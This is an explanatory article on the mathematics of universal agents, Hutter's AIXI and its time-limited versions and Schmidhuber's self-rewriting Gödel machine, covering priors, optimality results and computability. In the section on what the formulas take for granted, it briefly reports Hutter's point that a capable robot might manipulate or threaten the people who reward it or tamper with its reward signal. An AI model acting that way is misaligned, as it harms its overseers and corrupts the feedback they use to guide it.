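# Schmidhuber's and Hutter's universal agents and the goal of a naturalistic AI design

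## Agents, environments and formal proof: the background

A universal agent is designed to do well in every environment of a very broad class, such as all those that a computer program could generate. In the early 2000s, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same Swiss institute, described such agents mathematically. Hutter's AIXI plans for every computable environment at once and gives simpler ones more weight. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code when it has proved that the change is useful.

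How close do Schmidhuber's and Hutter's designs come to describing an AI that understands itself as part of the world and can safely change itself? A robot's computer sits in the same room as the things the robot moves, and it can overheat or lose power, so a complete account of the robot's world has to include the robot. An agent that can edit its own program also needs some reason to expect that the edited version will pursue the original goals.

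### Two researchers at one institute

According to the *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter earned a doctorate in physics in Munich and has worked on universal agents since 2000, first at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, and later at the Australian National University and DeepMind. Schmidhuber, who received a doctorate in computer science in Munich in 1991, had directed IDSIA since 1995, according to a biography on VideoLectures.

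The theory is slightly older than Hutter's IDSIA papers. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, April 2000) already described both AIXI and a version with limited computing time. The report lists a street address in Munich, and Hutter presented it at IDSIA on 5 April. That December he restated the theory in an IDSIA technical report, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000). In the 2001 conference version, Hutter acknowledges support from a Swiss National Science Foundation grant to Schmidhuber. A book on the theory followed in 2005.

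Schmidhuber released the first version of *Gödel Machines* (2003), which presents the other design, on 25 September 2003 and the fifth in December 2006. According to its reference list, Schmidhuber's grant funded the work for three of Hutter's papers from 2001 and 2002. Schmidhuber also suggests that a Gödel machine could start with Hutter's time-limited agent as its problem solver and replace it after finding a provably better one.

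### A robot, a lamp and a lever

A robot with a camera and a lever faces a lamp. At each time step, the robot takes an action, either pressing the lever or waiting, and then receives a percept. The percept consists of an observation, here a camera image of the lamp, and a numerical reward. The environment is whatever produces the percepts. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) define a history as the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy as a function that assigns a next action to every possible history, including histories that never occur.

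Suppose that at every step the lamp is independently lit or dark with equal probability. A press earns 1 if the latest image shows the lamp lit and −1 if it shows the lamp dark, and waiting earns 0. A short history might be: wait, (lit, 0); press, (dark, 1); wait, (lit, 0). One sensible policy is to press whenever the latest image shows a lit lamp and wait otherwise. Over ten steps, a robot with this policy waits at the first step because it has no image yet, then earns an average of half a point on each of the other nine, for an average total of 4.5. A robot that presses at every step averages zero.

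Utility is the quantity that the agent has to maximize. In Schmidhuber's standard case it is the expected sum of rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the agent's lifetime *T*:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

The expectation E averages over the ways the environment might react. Schmidhuber allows other choices, such as the worst case. For agents with no fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter multiply each reward by a discount factor that shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

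The designer has to express every goal through the reward, which is a single number. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and suggests a reward that combines the robot's battery level and physical condition with a teacher's praise or punishment.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept for every history and every new action. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The agent starts without this rule and has to learn about it from the history. In the 2001 paper, Hutter draws the agent and environment as two separate computing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine does its internal work on tapes that the other cannot access.

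That drawing is an example of the Cartesian picture, in which the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels, much as a person plays a video game. Wyeth and Hutter apply this comparison to AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the naturalistic picture, in which the agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts.

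### Programs, and answers that settle down

A program is a finite string of bits that tells a computer what to do. The usual mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as input. A function is computable if some program gives the right value for every input and then stops. In the 1930s, Gödel, Church and Turing separately developed definitions of computability that proved to cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions that any mechanical method can compute.

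Many well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no single program can do correctly in all cases. A computer can still solve this problem in a weaker sense. It prints "no", starts running the given program, and changes the answer to "yes" if that program stops. The printed answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, but an observer can never be sure that a "no" is final.

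A function of this kind is computable in the limit, meaning that some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which an operator can stop at any time to get a provisional answer. Converging in this way is the most an ordinary computer can do for a function it cannot compute outright, and they argue that an ideal agent that is not even computable in the limit would be useless as a guide to practical research.

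AIXI is not computable. By contrast, Schmidhuber stresses in the lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine* that a Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with special software and has no more computing power than a Turing machine.

### The Solomonoff prior

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment needs a way to spread its initial belief over the possibilities. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each program that generates the data a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight.

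Suppose the robot leaves the lever alone and watches the lamp. Its first four images are 0101, where 1 means lit and 0 means dark. Suppose also that only three programs have an output that begins with 0101.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 8/64 | 0101 0101… |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 = 4/64 | 0101 1111… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0101 0000… |

The prior weight of 0101 is the sum, 13/64. A and C continue with 0 and B continues with 1, so the probability that the lamp is dark in the next image is 9/13, or about 0.69. If it is dark, B drops out. A then has 8/64 of the remaining 9/64, so the probability that the lamp lights up after that is 8/9. Learning here consists only of removing programs that have failed and adding up the weights of the rest.

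The general formula, for a string of data *x* and a universal Turing machine *U*, is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p for which the output of U begins with x.

M(x) is also the probability that *U* prints something beginning with *x* when coin flips supply its program, since the chance of flipping a particular three-bit program, for example, is 1/8.

The real sum includes infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever print *x*, so M is incomputable. A computer can still approximate M from below by running more programs for longer and adding each program's weight once its output matches. Because this total never falls, M is called lower semicomputable. Predictions are harder to compute because they are ratios of two such sums, and an estimate of a ratio can rise or fall. They are computable only in the limit. The probabilities of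 the possible next bits also add up to less than 1, because some programs print 0101 and then nothing more, so their weight counts toward 0101 but toward neither continuation.

The reason to use this prior is a convergence theorem. Let μ be the true probability rule behind the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. By Solomonoff's theorem, as Hutter states it in the 2001 paper, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities sum over all time to less than ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693 plus the constant, however much data there is. The theorem assumes that μ is computable, so it doesn't cover a world that no program can generate.

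The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. If a translation program of *c* bits lets one machine run the other's programs, the weights on the two machines differ by a factor of at most about 2^c. Hutter regards the effect as marginal for problems of realistic size, where K(μ) is much larger than *c*. His answer is reasonable for long runs of data but weaker for an agent's first few decisions, which depend mostly on the prior.

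Solomonoff's learner is a spectator. To get an agent, Hutter lets each program read the agent's actions as well, and adds planning.

### Formal systems and Gödel's second theorem

The Gödel machine relies on a different tradition, mathematical logic. A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, one axiom might be that if the lamp is lit at step 5, a press at step 5 earns 1, and another might be that the lamp is lit at step 5. The rule *modus ponens* then yields a third line, that a press at step 5 earns 1, which completes the proof.

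A computer can check any such list. It can also search for proofs by generating candidate lists one after another and checking each. A program that does this, the proof searcher, will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, it may run forever.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a machine that rewrote itself based on such a system's proofs could end up with any code. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because every sound system is consistent but some consistent systems prove false statements.

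In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its language neither provable nor refutable. (This wording includes a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser.) The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that this theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, and that people can convincingly establish the consistency of many systems by other means.

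The theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but not sound. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "arithmetic is inconsistent". Adding that statement as an axiom therefore produces a consistent system, even though the axiom is false.

Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine, which acts only on proofs, must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that in some contrived environments it will never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. This does not trouble him, because he thinks people could not do much better without a proof either. The machine also cannot use its own standard of proof to show that this standard is trustworthy. A sound system is consistent, so a system that could prove its own soundness could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Löb's theorem (1955) sharpens this limit.

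### What "asymptotically optimal" hides

Hutter and Schmidhuber both make optimality claims about running time, many of them asymptotic. An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if, as problems grow, its running time stays within a constant factor of the best possible. Computer scientists write this in O()-notation, which drops constant factors. Algorithms that take *n*² steps and 10^1000 · *n*² steps on a problem of size *n* are both O(*n*²).

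Leonid Levin's universal search method, published in 1973, shows where such factors come from. It applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check. The method divides computing time among all programs, giving each program of *l* bits a share of roughly 2^(−l), and tests their outputs. If a 3-bit program finds the solution in 1,000 steps, the search needs about 8,000. The factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem, so the method is asymptotically optimal. But for a solver of 3,322 bits (about 415 bytes, which is tiny for real software), the factor is around 10^1000. Schmidhuber says the typical constants in Levin's search and in Hutter's time-limited agent are far larger than that.

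He illustrates the problem with his own lever example, in which the best course is to keep pressing the lever forever. Hutter's time-limited agent first spends a long setup phase earning no reward. The length of that phase is a constant, so O()-notation omits it, but every step counts when utility is the sum of rewards over a lifetime. The constant is so large that a robot would reach the end of any realistic lifetime before its first press.

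## AIXI and its time-limited versions

In AIXI, a hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Its weight depends on its length, as in the Solomonoff prior.

### The action formula

With *a* for actions, *e* for percepts and *r* for rewards, Hutter's formula from 2000 for AIXI's next action is

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

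Here *k* is the current step and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. The final sum runs over every program *q* that prints the percepts e₁ … eₘ when it reads the actions a₁ … aₘ. Argmax selects the action with the highest value. The 2005 book, whose definitions Leike and Hutter use, also covers discounted rewards and plans with no last step, but the structure is the same.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce the real history so far, followed by one imagined continuation to step *m*. A program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes nothing. The bracket before this sum contains the total reward in the imagined continuation.

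The remaining symbols work backward from step *m* to the present. The sum over eₘ averages over the last percept, and the maximum over aₘ then gives the best last action for each possible history up to that point. The same two operations repeat for step *m* − 1 and so on down to step *k*. Maximum and sum must alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the previous percept, so it can respond differently to different percepts.

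AIXI plans using ordinary decision theory. If an agent knew the true probability rule μ, it could put μ in place of the innermost sum and the result would be the optimal policy. Hutter's contribution was to use the Solomonoff-style mixture instead of μ. As in Solomonoff's method, the agent learns only by eliminating failed programs.

### An example with two levers

Suppose the robot now has a left and a right lever, and only two programs are possible. Environment A, a 3-bit program, gives a reward of 0.5 for each pull of the left lever and nothing for the right. Environment B, a 5-bit program, gives a reward of 1 for each pull of the right lever and nothing for the left. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. The formula leaves out this normalization because dividing every value by the same number does not change which action is best.

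With a horizon of one step, the left lever is worth 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 and the right lever 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, so the robot pulls left. With a horizon of two steps, it also has to consider what it will know after the first pull:

| First pull | Total if A is true (0.8) | Total if B is true (0.2) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5, then left for 0.5: 1 | 0, then right for 1: 1 | 1.0 |
| Right | 0, then left for 0.5: 0.5 | 1, then right for 1: 2 | 0.8 |

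The robot pulls the left lever again. If the reward is 0, A is eliminated, because under A the reward would have been 0.5. All the weight is now on B, and the robot switches to the right lever. If the reward is 0.5, B is eliminated and the robot stays with the left lever.

The table also shows why the alternation matters. If the robot had to fix both pulls in advance, its best plan would be to pull left twice, for a value of 0.8 · 1 = 0.8. Choosing the second pull after seeing the first reward adds the other 0.2.

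In a noisy world, a single percept seldom rules out an environment completely. Hutter shows that, up to a constant factor, AIXI's sum over programs equals a weighted sum over all probabilistic environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. In this weighted sum, a percept lowers the weight of the environments that made it unlikely.

### How far ahead the agent plans

A longer horizon can make AIXI explore. If the left lever in the example instead gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, pulling it reveals nothing, and *m* left pulls yield 0.5*m*. Trying the right lever once and then using whichever lever is better yields 0.6*m* − 0.4 on average. The two plans tie at a horizon of four steps, and at five or more the robot tries the right lever first. AIXI has no separate rule for exploration, but explores when, according to its prior, the information is worth more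 than the reward it gives up.

The choice of *m* therefore affects behavior, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed *m* is correct if the designer knows the agent's lifetime. Discounting by a constant factor per step replaces *m* with another arbitrary time scale. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and compares this to how people of age *k* seldom plan for more than about the next *k* years.

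Simply letting *m* go to infinity can fail badly. Hutter imagines a job in which any √*l* consecutive days of work earn *l* days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 and rests for 100. If it alternated 2 days of work with 4 of rest, it would get only about 73 days of holiday. But an agent with an unlimited lifetime can always earn a longer holiday by working another day, so it works forever and gets no reward. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly, so the cause is the infinite horizon, not AIXI's way of learning.

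### What Hutter proved about optimality

The mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent actually produces, much as in Solomonoff's theorem. Hutter therefore expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. He presented universal optimality as a claim that still needed a precise definition and a proof.

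Two of Hutter's own examples show why a proof is hard to get. In the first, the agent's first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and the actions have opposite results in two equally simple environments. Whatever the agent does first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of them. In the second, only one of a huge number of actions earns a reward, like a password. If the password has 30 bits, an agent may need about a billion attempts, although the environment takes only about 30 bits to describe. Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error for a 30-bit rule is about 21 plus a constant. Hutter points out that no comparable bound holds for any unbiased agent, including AIXI.

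Hutter therefore turned to weaker properties. His *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves two main results about agents that maximize expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that the mixture agent is Pareto optimal if every environment has a positive weight. The value of a policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. A policy that was never worse than the mixture agent and somewhere better would therefore have a higher weighted average, but the mixture agent by definition has the highest one. For the same reason, the mixture agent is also "balanced" Pareto optimal, meaning that if a rival policy gains in some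 environments, its weighted losses in the others are at least as large as its weighted gains.

The second property concerns learning. A policy is self-optimizing for a class if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the mixture agent for that class is too. The condition holds for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. It also holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, which are environments with observable states in which no action has irreversible consequences. It fails for the class of all computable environments, because that class contains the pair in which the first action determines all later rewards. The theorem therefore applies to mixture agents whose priors are restricted to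 suitable classes, and gives no guarantee for AIXI itself.

### A universal machine that locks the agent in

AIXI's weights, like those of the Solomonoff prior, depend on the choice of universal machine. Hutter considered this choice minor, which is fair for prediction because changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

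Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, for example "always pull the left lever", and an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. The dogmatic prior is a new mixture that gives the hell environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, where ε is a small number. This is a legitimate universal prior because every environment still has a positive weight.

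While the agent follows the policy, the two components predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight between them. The hell environment keeps probability 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 when ε = 0.01. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, a deviation is worth at most 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from pulling the left lever, it therefore keeps pulling it and never tests the right one.

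This prior can make AIXI follow even a poor policy. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with reward 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then scores an average of 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead would abandon the policy, because it ignores later punishment.

A second construction, the indifference prior, works for agents with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. The universal machine reads *m* extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Since all settings of these bits have equal weight, the scrambled actions look random whatever the agent does. Under this prior, the agent's actions make no difference to its expected rewards, so every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural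 because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer and its definition depends on the agent's lifetime.

Requiring short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one would exclude machines with complicated biases but still allow simple ones such as "always pull left". For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, programs for the standard machine need at most 7 extra bits to run on the bad one. In the other direction, the translation program has to describe the dogma, ε and the standard machine, which takes few bits if the dogma is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine counts as standard. Markus Müller earlier tried to define a natural machine by averaging over how easily universal machines simulate one another, but this failed because the required average does not exist.

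A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data correct a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its prior makes an action look terrible, it never collects the evidence that would prove the prior wrong.

### Why Pareto optimality says so little

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose the robot can wait, which gets no reward in environment A or B. If these were the only environments, waiting forever would not be Pareto optimal, since pulling left does better in A and no worse in B. But the class of all computable environments also contains one that gives a reward of 1 at every step to an agent that waits at the first step, and 0 at every step to any other agent. Pulling left does worse there, so it no longer does at least as well as waiting in every environment.

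The general proof shows that if a rival beats a policy in one environment, the policy beats the rival in another. The two must choose different actions after some history. One can therefore define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because it has to store only one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including AIXI and the policy of a robot that never moves.

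Balanced Pareto optimality is a stricter requirement, but it depends entirely on how environments are weighted. It amounts to having the highest Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's score is its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the top score by definition if AIXI and the score use the same universal machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal machine.

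*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the Legg–Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. That is correct for a fixed universal machine, but a ranking of agents by this score is only as well justified as the choice of that machine.

### The notion of optimality that remains

AIXI always maximizes expected reward under its own prior, and it learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. In 2003 Hutter suggested that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians do with a Bayesian solution to a bandit problem. This means accepting the prior as given. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its behavior depends on the choice of universal machine.

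Researchers have also looked for guarantees about an agent's long-run behavior that do not depend on the choice of universal machine. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable one shrinks to zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no agent can achieve this. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrink to zero. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not meet even this condition. BayesExp, which Lattimore designed by adding bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, meets it with any universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

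*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead weakens the requirement of strong asymptotic optimality. According to the paper, the 2011 result means that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, achieves strong asymptotic optimality even within a tolerance ε, for any ε below 1/4. The paper's agent, AIQI, satisfies a weaker condition. It predicts future reward directly from the history and the action, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action with a fixed probability at each step.

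Leike and Hutter are not satisfied with weak asymptotic optimality either. An agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, a low-reward part of the environment that it can never leave. Every policy earns about the same small reward there, so the agent's reward is close to the best achievable. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. For a robot that can break, such a guarantee may be worse than none. Leike and Hutter leave open which criterion a generally intelligent agent should meet.

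### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI's prior is incomputable for the same reason as the Solomonoff prior. Hutter described AIXI in 2003 as only asymptotically computable, which suggests that a program given more and more time would eventually settle on AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter proved that this is false by default.

The first problem is a tie, where the two levers have exactly the same value. A program that estimates both values ever more accurately may keep switching which lever it ranks slightly higher and never settle. Either lever would be a correct choice, but the program cannot determine that the values are equal. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within ε of the best.

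The second reason concerns infinite horizons. AIXI's mixture, like the Solomonoff prior, loses some weight to programs that stop printing, which can be read as a chance that the environment ends. The 2005 book's definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and verifying that a program will print forever is harder than waiting for its next output. Under this definition, even an ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is not computable in the limit, but it becomes so if value is defined recursively, so that each reward counts when it arrives. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a weakly asymptotically optimal agent based on BayesExp that is also computable in the limit.

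A robot has to act at a definite time, but computability in the limit does not guarantee an answer by then. AIXI's definition also deliberately counts only the data the agent needs, not the computation. Hutter illustrates this with RSA encryption. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI has almost nothing left to learn, because a short program can find the key's prime factors and decode the message. The program's astronomical running time does not affect its weight.

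### Levin search

Hutter's time-limited algorithms build on Levin's universal search, which runs all programs, gives shorter ones more computing time and tests every output. Levin's search handles inversion problems, where one is given a function *g* and a value *x* and must find some *y* with g(*y*) = *x*. It needs no proofs because it can check each output by applying *g*.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase *i*, each program of length *l* < *i* bits starts from the beginning and gets 2^(*i* − *l*) steps. A 3-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, including the test of its output, succeeds in phase 13, when it gets 2^(13 − 3) = 1,024 steps.

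Levin search depends on a fast way to verify proposed solutions. Hutter's counterexample is multiplying two large matrices. Levin search would have to verify a great many proposed products, and as far as he knew, verifying each one takes about as long as a fast multiplication. Levin search does not suit reinforcement learning either, because an agent cannot check an action by trying it and then undoing it.

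### HSEARCH

The 2002 paper replaces the test with a proof. Its algorithm, now usually called HSEARCH, starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be correct. It then looks for a faster program that provably computes the same function. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The first gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in a fixed formal system in order of length. It looks for proofs that some program *p* gives the same output as the specification for every input and that its running time never exceeds a bound *t*. It puts each such pair of program and bound on a list.
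2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the listed time bounds for the actual input *x*, dividing its time among them by length as in Levin search, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time and switching whenever the second process finds a better program. When a run finishes, HSEARCH prints the result and stops.

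For every program *p* with a provable time bound *t*, the total running time on *x* is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. The first budget large enough for *p* is at most 2*t* steps, and all budgets up to and including that one add up to less than 4*t*. Because the third process gets 80% of the computing time, this takes less than 5*t* in total. The main term no longer contains Levin's large multiplying factor. If someone could prove that matrices can be multiplied much faster than by any known method, HSEARCH would already be within a factor of 5 of the new method on large enough matrices, without anyone having added that method to it.

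The large factor has moved into *d* and *c*. The constant *d* is 40 · 2^(length of *p* plus length of *t*). If *p* and *t* together take 100 bits, *d* is about 5 · 10^31. The constant *c* covers the search for the proof and grows as 2^(length of the proof) times the square of that length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, *c* exceeds 10^300 steps. Since *c* does not depend on *x*, it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but no such input would fit into the observable universe. Hutter calls his bounds for *c* and *d* tremendous, and offers the work partly as a warning against trusting O()-notation.

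HSEARCH also needs a formal specification, which a robot in an unknown environment lacks because nobody can write down in advance the correct action for each history.

### AIXItl

Hutter's time-limited agent, AIXI*tl*, is meant to do at least as well as any agent program that is at most *l* bits long and uses at most *t* steps per action.

Running all such programs is easy in principle, but choosing which one to follow is difficult. Hutter requires each program to output an action and an estimate of its future reward at every step. AIXI*tl* takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. To keep programs from being chosen because of inflated estimates, it admits only those with a proof that, after every possible history, the estimate is at most the program's true expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture.

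The algorithm first goes through a setup phase:

1. Generate every string of a chosen length *P* and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overstates its value.
2. Keep the programs for which such a proof turns up, and discard those longer than *l* bits.
3. Modify each remaining program so that if it has not answered within *t* steps, it stops and states a value of zero.

AIXItl then repeats the same cycle for the rest of its lifetime, in which it runs all remaining programs on the history, selects the one with the highest value estimate, performs that program's action and receives the next percept.

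Suitable candidates exist. A computer can approximate from below the best value achievable under the mixture. A program can run this approximation for a fixed number of steps, then state the value it has reached and suggest the corresponding action. It is easy to prove that the stated value is never too high. With enough time, such programs come arbitrarily close to the optimum, so Hutter expects AIXI*tl* to approach AIXI as all three limits grow.

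Setup takes on the order of *P*² · 2^*P* steps, and each action takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits and *t* is a million steps, one action takes about 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need around 40 billion years for that action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Setup takes even longer, since a proof about a program has to include the program and is typically much longer than the program itself. If proofs of 200 bits were enough, setup would take more than 10^64 steps.

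The guarantee also has gaps that more computing power would not close. Hutter notes that AIXI*tl* surpasses only programs that can justify their actions. A program may choose excellent actions but be unable to output a high value for them, or there may be no proof that it never overstates their value, even if it never does. The selected program can also change at every step, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from a player with a different strategy.

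| Method | Goes through | Requires | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | all programs | a quick test of each answer | 2^*l* times that of a successful program |
| HSEARCH | all proofs | proof of correct output and of a time bound | 5 times the bound, plus huge additional terms |
| AIXI*tl* | all proofs up to a fixed length, then all admitted programs | proof that a program never overstates its value | *t* · 2^*l* per action, after a far longer setup |

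In both HSEARCH and AIXI*tl*, the proof searcher is fixed. HSEARCH checks proofs in the same order however many it has already found. AIXI*tl* searches only once, before its first action, so nothing it learns later can affect the search. Both can discover better programs for the task, but neither can replace its proof searcher, even if a short proof would show that a much better one exists. Schmidhuber calls such methods hardwired, and his Gödel machine is an attempt to make the proof searcher improvable too.

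Researchers who wanted a working agent did not use proof search. Hutter reports that a 2011 approximation of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* notes that the brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

### What the formulas take for granted

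AIXI and AIXI*tl* share several assumptions about how an agent relates to its world, and some critics regard these as disqualifying.

Both assume the Cartesian picture, in which the agent and its environment interact only through a fixed channel. The environment therefore cannot slow down the agent's computation or change its list of possible actions.

The reward arrives through the same channel, from outside. Hutter saw in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent physical robot might therefore manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or tamper with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist tampering where reward depends on survival, for the same reason that most people avoid hard drugs. The theory does not require an external reward, however. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI that receives only observations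 from its environment and maximizes a utility function of the whole history. An optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to its value.

In AIXI's formula, nothing can overwrite the agent's policy. When AIXI evaluates an action, every later maximum in the formula stands for a choice that AIXI itself will make by the same rule. A hypothesis can represent the end of all percepts, which one may interpret as death, but not a blow to the robot's computer that leaves the robot running and changes how it chooses its actions. Hutter discusses a robot whose battery runs out before it has learned to recharge it, and concludes that such a robot needs some built-in survival skills, but the formula represents a flat battery only as a long run of zero rewards.

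Finally, the environments are easier to compute than the agent. AIXI assigns weight only to environments that a computer can approximate from below, and a computer cannot approximate AIXI itself this way. The first AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI. Later agents such as reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI address this problem. AIXI*tl* is computable, so the mixture includes environments that contain a copy of it. But each of its candidate programs has only *t* steps per action, and the copy takes about 2^*l* times as many, so no candidate could simulate the copy step by step.

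## How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine can overwrite both its proof searcher and the program that chooses its actions, because it stores both in ordinary memory. HSEARCH and AIXI*tl*, by contrast, keep the proof searcher they start with. Before a Gödel machine makes a change, it must prove a target theorem, which is a statement of a particular form about how the change will affect its utility.

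### The contents of the memory

Schmidhuber describes a computer with a single life of discrete steps, numbered 1 to *T*. The state *s* is a string of bits that holds everything in the machine's storage at a given step. A fixed rule *F*, which represents the hardware, computes each new state from the previous state and the previous condition of the environment:

s(t) = F( s(t − 1), Env(t − 1) )

Four stretches of *s* have names:

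- *time* holds the number of the current step, which the hardware increments.
- *x* holds the input from the environment, such as a camera image and a reward. It changes only after a program has asked for new input.
- *y* holds the output, such as a signal that moves a robot's arm.
- *p* holds the software.

At step 1, *p* consists of an initial problem solver, e(1), and a proof searcher with its axioms. The two share the computing time. The problem solver can be any program that interacts with the environment, from a standard learning algorithm to AIXI*tl*, and is normally far from optimal. The design does not depend on one type of computer. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), Schmidhuber also allows a recurrent neural network, whose units feed back into one another, in which case *p* is the network's initial pattern of activity.

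Proof search takes up part of the machine's lifetime, so the standard utility, the expected sum of rewards up to *T*, accounts for the time spent searching. The machine can also increase this utility by extending its lifetime, for instance by refueling in time. The same framework allows other goals. For a machine that has to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), Schmidhuber suggests a reward of 1/*t* if the first proof or refutation takes *t* steps. An answer after 1,000 steps then earns ten times the reward of an answer after 10,000.

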